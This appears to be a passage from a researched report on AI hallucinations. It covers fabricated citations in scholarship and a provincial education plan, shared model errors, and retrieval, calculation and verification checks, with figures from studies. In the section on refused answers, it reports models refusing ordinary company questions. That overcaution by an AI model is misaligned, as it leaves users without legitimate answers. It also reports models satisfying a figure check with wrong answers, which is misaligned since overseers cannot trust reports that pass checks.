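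Denny and colleagues also used the strictest test. They searched by hand for each of 464 suspicious references, and a second person searched again for any that the first could not find. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained details they could show to be false. Their total is a minimum, both because the test was strict and because they followed up only 904 of the 73,968 references that software had failed to match to the publisher's records. Those 904 seemed to cite computing education venues. Seven papers in the main conference's 2026 proceedings, or 2.3%, contained at least one fabricated reference.

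Most suspicious references are genuine or honest mistakes. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check the 2,530 references their software had flagged. More than half were real publications, and another fifth were websites and other non-academic sources. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The tool that caught the most found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. A flag from such a tool is therefore a poor reason to accuse a student or colleague of misconduct.

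A reference can also be untraceable without AI. In an average year between 2020 and 2024, about 0.9% of the conference papers contained an invalid reference. If that rate had continued, it would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. One paper from 2022, for example, cites a 2021 conference talk that does not appear in that conference's proceedings. AI is still the most likely cause of the increase. On arXiv, subjects whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44. But as Badalova and Mayr point out, neither of the two largest studies proves that a model produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as other possible causes.

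### Who catches them

Authors may catch more fabricated references than anyone else. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for computer science references, and each model made up between 14% and 95% of them. Far fewer of the references in published papers are fabricated. Either few authors take references from a model or they remove most of the false ones before submitting, but it's impossible to tell which from the published papers alone.

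Most fabricated references get past both preprint moderators and journals. ArXiv's moderators reject papers with hallucinated references more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of such references still pass. This is perhaps unsurprising, since checking references isn't the moderators' job. Journals have less excuse, but when the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. If both rates applied to the same 100 hallucinated references, about 67 would reach publication.

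Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the medical papers with fabricated references when Topaz and colleagues audited them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Some of those papers were only weeks old, but many dated from 2023 to 2025.

The survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues suggests why fake references go uncorrected. In the survey, 41.5% said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Noticing a suspicious reference doesn't always lead to a correction, since 44.4% said they would ignore it or look into it privately. The sample is small, but people are more likely to understate their own carelessness than to exaggerate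 it.

Inexperienced authors miss more hallucinated references, as beginners missed more errors in the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. When the invented references named real people, those people tended to be well known, with 68.8% more publications than the authors in a matched set of genuine references. A famous name makes a false reference look more plausible, especially to a newcomer who knows a field's prominent researchers but not all their work.

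### Newfoundland and Labrador's plan for its schools

Newfoundland and Labrador had a second report with invented sources, this one about education. On 28 August 2025 the province published a ten-year plan with 110 recommendations for its schools and universities (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). Two weeks later CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, reported that the plan cited at least 15 articles and other documents that do not exist. One was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games* (CBC, quoted in Price, *Canada*, 2025).

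The government confirmed that the sources were fake, but the education minister, Bernard Davis, called it "preposterous" to think that AI had generated the plan (VOCM, 2025). He was responding to the suggestion that somebody had asked a chatbot for the whole document, including its 450 citations. A contributor who asked a chatbot for a handful of references could have caused the same problem, since the 15 fake sources were only about 3% of the citations.

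According to DigiconAsia (2025), some of the false references matched examples in style guides that the guides label as fictitious. A model might have picked these up from its training text, or a person might have pasted in a template and forgotten to replace it. The fabricated references are well documented, but their origin is still unknown.

In this case, readers caught the errors quickly, but only after the plan was published. The plan's authors and the minister admitted the mistakes and promised to correct them. VOCM reported that the president of the teachers' association said the episode was making teachers look at the recommendations differently. The known damage is therefore to confidence in the plan, and none of the coverage cited here describes a school that adopted a bad policy because of a nonexistent source. The plan had cost more than $755,000, and the government that took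 office later that year said it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

### False references and false beliefs

Even an exact count of fabricated references would not show that anybody believed something false because of them. An author may ask a chatbot for a reference to cite for a true statement that plenty of real research already supports. If the chatbot fabricates the reference, readers who accept the statement still believe something true. Other readers may skip the reference. To measure the harm, researchers would have to sample fabricated references, check whether the statements they were cited for are true, and find out whether later authors relied on those statements.

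Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated works, and that some appeared in systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a medical question and inform treatment. In one paper he examined, 18 of 30 references were fake, but he gave no figure for how often other papers or reviews cite fabricated works. An invented study has no patients or results for a review to include in its calculations, so it is more likely to support a sentence in the introduction than to change the estimated effect of a drug.

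The counts also leave out an error that may be more common, which is citing a real work for a statement it does not support. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) lists this as the third level of error in students' dissertations, after works that do not exist and real works cited with false details. A database search can expose a nonexistent work and sometimes false details, but checking whether a work supports a statement requires reading it. If the chatbot had given Daniel a real history of the cotton trade as its source for the claim that the owners gave in, his reference would have passed every check in the studies above, even though the book did not support the claim.

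The evidence is also thinnest for student work. Ali and Elawady planted 20 false references among 100 from dissertations to see whether ordinary chatbots could find them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten of the nonexistent works and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine. Because the researchers planted the fakes, the result doesn't show how many fake references students submit on their own.

### The same wrong answer, given separately

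A single model can give many users the same wrong answer, like the provider's "8%". GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong answer all 100 times on each of two mechanics questions from Deutsch and Oca, and almost half of the Munich statistics class received feedback based on the same outdated table. Temperature can vary a model's wording without changing the substance of its answer.

It is less clear whether different models make the same mistakes. In Randall's account of Saturn's test, models failed an average of 88% of the hard questions about money. If two models each fail 88% of the questions, they must both fail at least 76% of them, because each passes only 12%. That overlap doesn't mean they gave the same wrong answers, since one might have left out a deadline while the other invented an exemption.

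A saver who checks one chatbot against another would probably catch many invented answers but few outdated rules. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, as one would expect if each model was guessing. But without a search, models are likely to agree on an outdated contribution limit, because they will all have learned the old figure from much the same web pages. This difference is inferred from how models learn, and none of the studies cited here tests it on questions about money.

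In March 2024, Cho, Cho and Seo asked five models about 13 rumours and little-known facts concerning North Korea, a subject with few reliable sources (*Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, 2025). They asked in English, Korean and Chinese, and the accounts differed significantly by model and language. This is evidence that models don't all make the same mistakes, but the models tested are old and North Korea is a very different subject from pensions.

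Cho and colleagues warn that people who believe hallucinated answers may spread them as misinformation, though they did not measure this. They also report the objection that journalists, fact-checkers and other experts in a healthy democracy correct most falsehoods before they do much harm. They reply that North Korea is too closed for anyone to check claims about it. By contrast, the answer to Maria's question about her employer's match is easy to check, but no journalist will ever write about it, so the correction has to come from the provider or a colleague.

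Repetition may matter less than the number of people who ask the tool. Suppose each person who believes an error convinces $R$ others on average, and each of those does the same. If $R$ is below 1, one false answer eventually produces

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

believers. With an $R$ of 0.5 (an invented figure), the total is two. A tool that misleads 500 employees has already produced 500 believers, and repetition brings the total to about 1,000, assuming the chains don't overlap. None of the sources cited here measures $R$ for a hallucinated answer. Experiments on willingness to share, such as Li and Aral's, ask what people would do rather than follow what they did.

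Shared errors are also easier to catch, if complaints reach someone who can fix the tool. If each of the 500 employees has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the mistake, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or over 99%. After one complaint, the provider can correct the answer for everyone who asks later, whereas a complaint about a mistake that only one person made helps only that person. If the provider kept a record, it can also write to those who have already asked.

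### Could shared errors move markets?

Investors who misjudge a share independently tend to cancel each other out, because some think it is worth too much and others too little. If they all ask the same model, their mistakes may point in the same direction. Let each investor's error have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and let $r$ be the correlation between any two investors' errors. The variance of the average error of $n$ investors is

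$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

For 500 independent investors, the average error typically has a size of about $0.04\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about $0.55\sigma$, 12 times as large, and adding more investors hardly reduces it. (The correlation is invented, as nobody in the studies cited here has estimated it.)

Even then, a false answer would change a company's share price only if enough investors believed it and traded on it, and if better-informed traders did not take the other side. A large company's price is unlikely to move, because professional investors read its accounts and would profit from trading against the mistake. The price of a small company that few analysts follow would be more likely to move.

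Studies by Ross and Lo and by Bakshi and colleagues give some evidence that models recommend similar investments to different people. But people can get similar advice without sharing a false belief, and both studies used simulated requests, so no one invested any money.

None of the sources cited here shows a market price moving because investors received the same hallucinated answer, or measures whether people who use the same model make the same trades, so the effect on markets is still hypothetical. A researcher could test it by finding questions about a company to which a popular model repeatedly gives the same false answer, then checking whether small investors' trading in that company shifts when the model changes. An AI provider would have to supply some of the data.

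### Falsehoods that return through search and training data

A false answer can also seem to be confirmed by an independent source. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works they could not link to any real publication. Google Scholar builds such entries from the reference lists of other papers. Someone who doubts a reference and looks it up there may find the title, the authors and a note that others have cited it, and take this as proof that the work exists.

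Training data could have the same effect. Models learn partly from open-access papers, some of which now contain fabricated references, so Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn some of today's hallucinations as facts. This is reasonable, especially for a falsehood that many documents repeat, but they did not test it. Developers can also filter their training text, and a reference that appears once among trillions of words may have little effect on the model.

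The best-documented case of a repeated error is a wrong paper title. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite *AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty*, a well-known 2020 paper on image recognition, under a different title that ends in "under Data Shift". They traced the error to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the button that generates a citation returned the wrong title. Google Scholar lists 220 citations of that version. The error does little harm, because readers can still find the paper, and it could have spread without a language model. But it shows how far an error can spread when hundreds of authors trust the same convenient source, and a chatbot could be such a source.

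Other cases show only one step of this process. Google's AI Overview repeated the story about microscopic bees, which began as a human joke. The fictitious examples in Newfoundland's education plan came from style guides. None of the sources cited here traces a falsehood from a particular chatbot's answer into a document and then to another user through a search engine or a newer model. Such a case would be hard to document even if it were common, because the first answer is usually in a private conversation that the user may have deleted.

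Repetition can also hide fabricated references from the people who count them. When Zhao and colleagues could not find a title in their databases, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This was a sensible way to avoid accusing authors who had cited obscure but genuine works, but it would also exclude an invented book like Daniel's from the count of fabrications once enough people had copied the reference.

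## Checking answers before the user sees them: retrieval, calculation and verification

Readers noticed the invented sources in Newfoundland and Labrador's school plan only after the province had published it. The operator of a question-answering tool can try to catch such errors before anyone reads the answer.

Most designs for checking answers before the user sees them split the work into steps and use ordinary software for any step that doesn't need a language model. Suppose Maria asks her pension provider's tool for the 2025 free cash flow of Calder Foods, an invented company. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Calder's annual report lists these as £412 million and £150 million, so the answer is £262 million. The next column lists the 2024 figures, £380 million and £170 million, which give a free cash flow of £210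 million.

| Step | What the tool should do | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Recognise a request for a calculated figure for one company and year | It looks up the share price |
| Find the document | Open Calder's 2025 report | It opens an old report, or another company's |
| Select the passage | Pick out the cash flow statement | It misses the table or finds only half of it |
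| Extract the figures | Read £412 million and £150 million | It reads the 2024 column, or takes millions for thousands |
| Calculate | Subtract one from the other in code | The model guesses the difference |
| Write the answer | State £262 million and cite the page | It leaves out part of the question |
| Check each claim | Compare the answer with the report | It confirms that the page exists but not that the page supports the claim |
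| Decide | Answer, abstain or pass the question to a person | It answers regardless |

### Finding the right document and passage

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype of this kind for questions about American companies. The prototype interprets questions with a small model that chooses between options instead of writing text. This model routed 85% of 60 test questions correctly, compared with 65% for keyword rules and 52% for Mistral 7B, the general model that writes the prototype's answers. Mistral treated a request for AMD's current share price as a question about past accounts, with 97% confidence. A model that reasons step by step got 67% right but took about ten times as long as Mistral.

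Some questions are ambiguous even to a careful reader. When Spörer asked 20 models about Unilever's business segments, only two gave the expected answer, because the company's report divides the business in two different ways. Free cash flow is also ambiguous, since some companies deduct interest or lease payments as well. A good answer to Maria would include the definition used.

The prototype then searches the company's latest filing by both matching words and similar meaning. On 50 questions, it put a suitable passage among its top five results 76% of the time. Searching by words alone achieved 74%, and using another model to reorder the results made no difference. An earlier set-up had reached only 56%, partly because it did not search the latest annual report. The first version of the software also had a simple but damaging fault. Section headings appear twice in these reports, once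 in the table of contents, and the software stopped there, saving 40 characters of Nvidia's section on risks instead of about 115,000.

*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on company filings, distinguishes passages that a search never finds from passages that it ranks too low or buries among misleading ones. Cash flow questions are especially difficult because, as Spörer notes, reports often spread the figures over several pages. A search may return half of the table without the heading that gives the year.

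Spörer's results show how much a better search could achieve. If the search finds enough information for a share $r$ of the questions, the models' average accuracy is

$$0.779\,r + 0.120\,(1-r).$$

With the actual $r$ of 0.81, this is about 65%. Raising $r$ to 0.95 would increase it to about 75% without changing the models, assuming they could use the newly found passages as well as the others.

Retrieval can make a weak model much more accurate. In an early test by Kang and Liu, Llama 2 13B Chat matched 12.2% of stock symbols to the right company on its own and 68.5% when it could search Wikipedia. Its score on financial acronyms rose from 75.0% to 93.4%, but the acronyms came from a Wikipedia list, which made the answers easy to find.

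There is less evidence for tutors that use course material. In the visual data analysis course described earlier, lecture slides made GPT-5.2 much more accurate but made two small models less accurate. The test was multiple-choice and covered one course, and it doesn't show how often a tutor would find the right slide when searching a whole term's material during a conversation.

### Outdated documents

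A search can also return a document that is out of date. If last year's pension handbook is still in the provider's collection, its page on employer contributions will look almost identical to this year's, so a search for similar meaning may rank the old page as high as the new one. The obvious remedy is to store the start and end dates for each document and search only the documents in force.

The software also has to keep those dates current. Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype stores its record of a company's "latest" filing indefinitely, so it could keep using a report after a newer one has come out, a fault they list as unresolved. Its stored share prices expire after 60 seconds. Without live data, Mistral's prices for ten large companies were wrong by 210% on average, and its figures for Google and Amazon matched prices from before those companies split their shares. When given the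 live prices, it copied all ten correctly. None of the studies cited here compares answers about tax or pension rules with and without a date filter.

### Reading the right figure

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested whether models can extract a figure once they have the right page. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about filings by 45 large American companies. Each question came with three pages, and for 875 questions one of those pages contained the answer. The model had to give the figure and its units, name the page and quote the line exactly. Software then checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the figure.

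The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly with valid evidence, and the worst did so for 17.1%. Another 36 of Qwen's answers passed every check but were wrong, or about one in 21 of its answers that passed. For Microsoft's Phi-4, nearly one in four answers that passed was wrong.

Of the wrong answers that passed, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% came from the wrong column of the right line. When asked about a change in Bank of America's derivatives over nine months, Qwen quoted the correct line but chose −2,874 from its four figures instead of 3,145. The same could happen with Calder, where the line "Net cash from operations 412 380" supports 380 as well as 412 because the years are in the heading above.

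Nandula suggests making the model also quote the column heading and the statement of units. For American filings, a more direct fix may be to take the figure from the machine-readable labels that companies attach to their accounts, which record the period and unit of each number. Nandula used these labels as the answer key. This fix would not work for a pension handbook, which has no such labels.

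Telling a model which check its answer had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. But retrying never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it clearly increased that number. A model can satisfy the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong figure. Step-by-step reasoning worked better and cut the number of Qwen's wrong answers that passed from 36 to 16. But Qwen's accuracy also fell to 74.6%, largely because it often reached its length limit before answering.

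For the other 125 questions, the figure was not on any of the pages, so the right response was "not found". The ten models gave that response between 78% and 100% of the time. In total, 73 invented answers to these questions passed every check. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a model lacked the information it needed and calculated an answer from general financial knowledge instead of abstaining.

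Fixing one step can expose errors in the next. In one test of *FinSAgent* (2026), another system for company filings, about 15% of the system's errors were in rounding and precision. Simpler systems had no errors of this kind, probably because they had already failed to find or understand the evidence.

### Doing the sum in code

With tool calling, a conventional program does the arithmetic, but the model still has to specify the right calculation. In Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype, the code also chooses the formula, so the model only has to copy the result.

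| Who did the calculation | Right answers | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% of 100 | 0.4 seconds |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72% of 100 | 0.3 seconds |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 98% of 50 | 1.3 seconds |
| Python code | 100% of 100 | Under a millionth of a second |

Python's perfect score was guaranteed because the researchers also used Python to produce the answer key. The models' mistakes looked reasonable. Mistral reported a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise, and whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign. Strong models now make few such mistakes, but since running the code takes almost no resources, there is little reason to accept even a 2% error rate.

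A program can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer if it receives the wrong figures. If the previous step supplied Calder's 2024 column, the program would correctly subtract 170 from 380 and report £210 million. Kang and Liu's results on historical share prices have the same limit. Llama 2 7B Chat never gave an exact price unaided, but with one worked example it wrote a correct request to a price database every time. Kang and Liu marked only the request, not the answer a user would have read.

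### Checking each claim against its source

Suppose the tool's draft says that Calder's free cash flow rose from £210 million to £262 million because the company built fewer factories. A checker has to split this into separate claims. It can recalculate the two figures, but it can confirm the reason only by finding a sentence in the report that states it.

Many automatic checks are weaker than this. The one in Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype confirms that every cited passage exists and that every number matches a calculated result. When they asked the complete system two questions, both answers passed, although both were about the wrong company. When asked about Nvidia's revenue and margins, the prototype gave AMD's revenue under Nvidia's name and did not mention margins. It had taken the figures from a sample file that the developers had not yet replaced. Both answers also cited a passage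 for a sentence that the passage did not contain. Two questions to an unfinished prototype can't establish an error rate, but they show that wrong answers can pass the check. The researchers plan to add checks that the answer is about the right company, that each cited passage supports its sentence, and that the answer covers the whole question.

A check is also unreliable if it uses the same evidence as the answer. To measure this, the researchers took passages from real filings and changed one figure in each by 18% or 27%. Mistral then answered 60 questions from the altered passages and got every one wrong. Comparing its answers with the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, those where Mistral's figure was not in the passage. Comparing them with the original filings caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model tested on 40 questions, the two comparisons caught 68% and 90%.

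These are the best results an independent check could achieve, because the researchers supplied the correct original passage, which a working tool would have to retrieve. The check also tested only whether the figure appeared anywhere in that passage. With unaltered passages, Mistral still got half of the answers wrong, and neither check reduced these errors, presumably because a number taken from the wrong row also appears in the original.

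When the researchers instead gave Mistral a similar but irrelevant passage, it mostly declined to answer. A relevant passage with a wrong number in it was more dangerous. For Maria's question about her employer's match, a useful check would compare the answer with the scheme's official rules or the payroll system, rather than with the web page the tool had searched.

### Asking the same question several times

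Many questions have no convenient document to check against. An alternative is to have the model answer the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave this idea its best-known form. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, which it judges by asking whether each implies the other, so "£262 million" and "262 million pounds" go together. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the simplest version of their measure is

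$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

Suppose the tool answers Maria's question ten times. Six answers give £262 million, three give £210 million and one gives £412 million. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 .$$

The entropy of ten sampled answers is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ. The operator chooses a level above which the tool declines to answer or searches again.

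Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, on the scale used earlier for how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69. Semantic entropy sometimes raised false alarms, such as when it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreement about when a television service began.

Now suppose the tool reads the 2024 column every time, so that all ten answers give £210 million. There is one group with $p_c = 1$, and the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such systematic errors.

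In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but their repeated errors stayed level or increased.

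Repeated sampling may therefore become less useful as models improve. The detector's overall score is roughly the average of its scores on repeated and non-repeated errors, weighted by how common each is. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector scored 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on the others. Its overall score would be about 0.67 if half of the model's errors were repeated, and about 0.57 if three-quarters were.

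Newer comparisons give semantic entropy lower scores than the 2024 paper did. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on four open models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering, and between 0.51 and 0.61 on answers written from retrieved documents. The drop has several possible causes, because *OpenHalDet* used different models and questions, and five samples where Farquhar and colleagues had used ten.

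Two methods that look for signs of error in the model's internal activity scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering. Even the probability the model gave to its own single answer scored 0.67 to 0.76, without repeated sampling. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.60, while the best combination of 31 signals scored 0.82. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains models to vary their answers more, so that uncertainty is easier to see. Methods that use internal activity need full access to the model, which a pension provider renting a commercial model usually doesn't have.

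### Asking a second model

An error that one model makes repeatedly might not recur in a different model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, and also looked for signs of error in the second model's internal activity. Adding these signs raised detection scores on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

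*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The tests were mostly multiple-choice, which inflates the figure. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

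The 60% applies only when both models are wrong. Suppose the first model is wrong 5% of the time, and the second is also wrong on half of those questions (both numbers are invented). The two would then agree on a wrong answer $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 1.5%, of the time. Comparing their answers would expose the rest of the first model's errors, but it wouldn't show which model was right.

Studies of models that mark other models' work also disagree about how often different judges make the same errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models from different developers overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, even when the researchers used more advanced models. The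 studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result settles what would happen with pension questions.

Whether two models use the same evidence can matter more than whether they share training. Mistral and DeepSeek come from different developers, but their accuracy with the altered filings was 0% and 3%, respectively. If the provider's handbook page is out of date, a second model that reads the same page will probably confirm the old figure.

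In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%, still missing more than 40%. This pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper, lightweight reviewer was no better than the original model.

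AI reviewers can also accept wrong answers too readily. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted. An operator who reports that "a second AI has checked this" should therefore know how many planted errors it catches.

### Delay, cost and refused answers

These checks vary widely in the time and computation they need. In Rajpurohit and colleagues' two complete runs, the answers took about 9 and 32 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for Mistral to write or classify text, and the calculations and checks done in code added almost none. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, though running the attempts side by side limits the delay. In Nandula's test, step-by-step reasoning made the models generate 8 to 67 times as much text.

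Stricter checks also withhold correct answers. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) compared two ways of making older OpenAI models abstain. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate that blocked an answer if the model's repeated answers disagreed, if rephrasing the question changed the answer, or if few of its words came from the supplied text. The gate let GPT-4o answer seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other, because the model kept choosing the same side. The same could happen if a search returned both last year's handbook and this year's. The instruction prevented all seven errors, but it also made GPT-4o refuse one of the ten questions it could have answered. Ten questions of each kind are too few for reliable rates, but the result fits Alansari and Luqman's conclusion that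 no single method works everywhere and that operators should combine several.

Some refusals are unrelated to accuracy. In Spörer's test, three DeepSeek models refused five ordinary questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company, because its annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused six questions about Nintendo for no obvious reason through its developer's own service, but answered them through another provider. Such refusals were very rare overall, but a saver could not tell one from a sensible abstention.

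Whether a tool should withhold the answers its checks flag depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its checks flag eight of the ten wrong answers and nine of the right ones (these numbers are invented, but not far from some of the rates above). If the tool withholds all 17 flagged answers, users receive 83, of which two are wrong. Users lose nine right answers and are spared eight wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good.

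Having a person review the 17 flagged answers would recover most of the nine correct ones, but those users would have to wait. Nearly half of the answers the reviewer read would be wrong, compared with one in ten if the reviewer read all 100, as the human tutors did with every message in the LearnLM trial. The reviewer would have more reason to stay alert, but would never see the two errors that the check had missed.

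## Helping users notice errors: warnings, confidence signals and teaching

Some wrong answers get past every check an operator runs, so only the user can catch them. Operators try to help with warnings, signals on particular answers and designs that slow people down, and schools teach pupils how chatbots go wrong. A remedy works if it makes people doubt false answers more than true ones, or sends them to another source. One that makes people doubt all answers equally may do more harm than good, as it would have for Deutsch and Oca's engineering students if their tool had been fairly accurate.

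When fewer people accept a wrong answer, many experiments can't show whether they checked it or stopped believing the tool altogether. Blanchard and colleagues found that researchers usually design a warning or signal to influence people's skepticism, then record only whether they relied on the answer.

### Warnings on every answer

The easiest remedy is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" beside every reply. Kıyak and colleagues tested that warning on medical students who were using ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues report that it made no significant difference to whether the students took ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues tested how sources and disclaimers on AI-generated misinformation affected what people believed and were willing to share. The measures that focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce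 the influence of the specific falsehoods.

A warning on every answer carries no information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a tool is right with probability $p$, and a signal appears on a share $h$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. The chance that an answer with the signal is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,h}{(1-p)\,h + p\,f} .$$

A blanket warning flags every answer, so $h$ and $f$ are both 1 and the chance that a flagged answer is wrong stays at $1-p$. The signal imagined earlier flagged 20 answers in every 100 and caught four of the five errors, which raises that chance from 5% to 20%.

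A blanket warning can still help people who know enough to tell true answers from false ones themselves. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 US adults 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle inventions and six contained blatant ones. For a question about the Sun's colour seen from space, the true answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet and the blatant one was neon green. With every answer, 212 randomly chosen participants saw a warning about possible inaccuracies. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

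| Average accuracy rating | True | Subtly false | Blatantly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of the false answers but not the true ones, so it did not simply make people more distrustful overall. The effect was small, however, widening the gap between true and subtly false answers from 0.69 to 0.87 points. The warning's effect on how well people separated true from false was 0.01 in partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the falsehood itself. Even with the warning, subtly false answers averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

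The conditions also made the warning more likely to work. Two-thirds of the answers were false, the questions avoided obscure subjects, and the researchers asked for an accuracy rating every time. Kıyak and colleagues' students were trying to reach a diagnosis, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot. Maria has no idea what her employer's match should be, so even with a warning she would have little knowledge to check the answer against.

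Before rating each answer, Nahar and colleagues' participants could click to like, dislike or share it. The warning increased dislikes but had no clear effect on likes or shares. Even the truth of an answer hardly affected sharing (effect size 0.02, compared with 0.44 for likes). A warning that slightly changes what people believe is therefore unlikely to do much to stop them sharing errors. However, clicking "share" in a survey sends nothing to anyone, and people may take more care when sharing with friends or colleagues.

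Many users already know what the warning tells them. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students who all agreed beforehand that language models can produce false information. Eight of them still did not check a chatbot's answers to questions about current events.

### Signals on particular answers

Steyvers and colleagues found that expressions of doubt helped readers when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In Li, Song and colleagues' follow-up to the statistics experiment, the chatbot expressed uncertainty every time, which amounts to a blanket warning. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers but also used the chatbot less, and the researchers conclude that the signal needs to be more credible.

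The same experiment tested shorter replies. Learners who got them were better at spotting errors that involved faulty logic, which suggests they were more skeptical, but they didn't turn to other resources any more often.

Li, Liu and colleagues recorded whether students consulted another source. Students checked 3 of the 16 answers that the chatbot stated without a caveat, 3 of the 6 that hinted at out-of-date knowledge, and 3 of the 4 that recommended checking. They always looked elsewhere when the chatbot gave no answer. The counts are tiny, and the researchers did not assign the wording at random, but the pattern matches the six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues, in which an opening "I'm not sure" also led to more checking.

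Highlighting is more precise than a disclaimer because it marks the doubtful words within an answer. Blanchard and colleagues report that highlighting low-confidence text can change what people do, but that organisations would find it harder to introduce than a disclaimer. Highlighting also misses errors in text the model generates with high confidence, such as a figure from last year's handbook, and these unmarked errors might look safer than they would without highlighting.

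A separate experiment by Bo and others compared a disclaimer, highlighting and implicit answers on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. An implicit answer gives advice that supports a conclusion without stating it, so the user has to work it out. The experiment measured both appropriate reliance and overreliance, which is the right test because a signal that makes people reject bad advice may also make them reject good advice. Blanchard and colleagues' table of experiments lists these measures but not the results, so it doesn't show whether any of the three signals made people reject correct advice.

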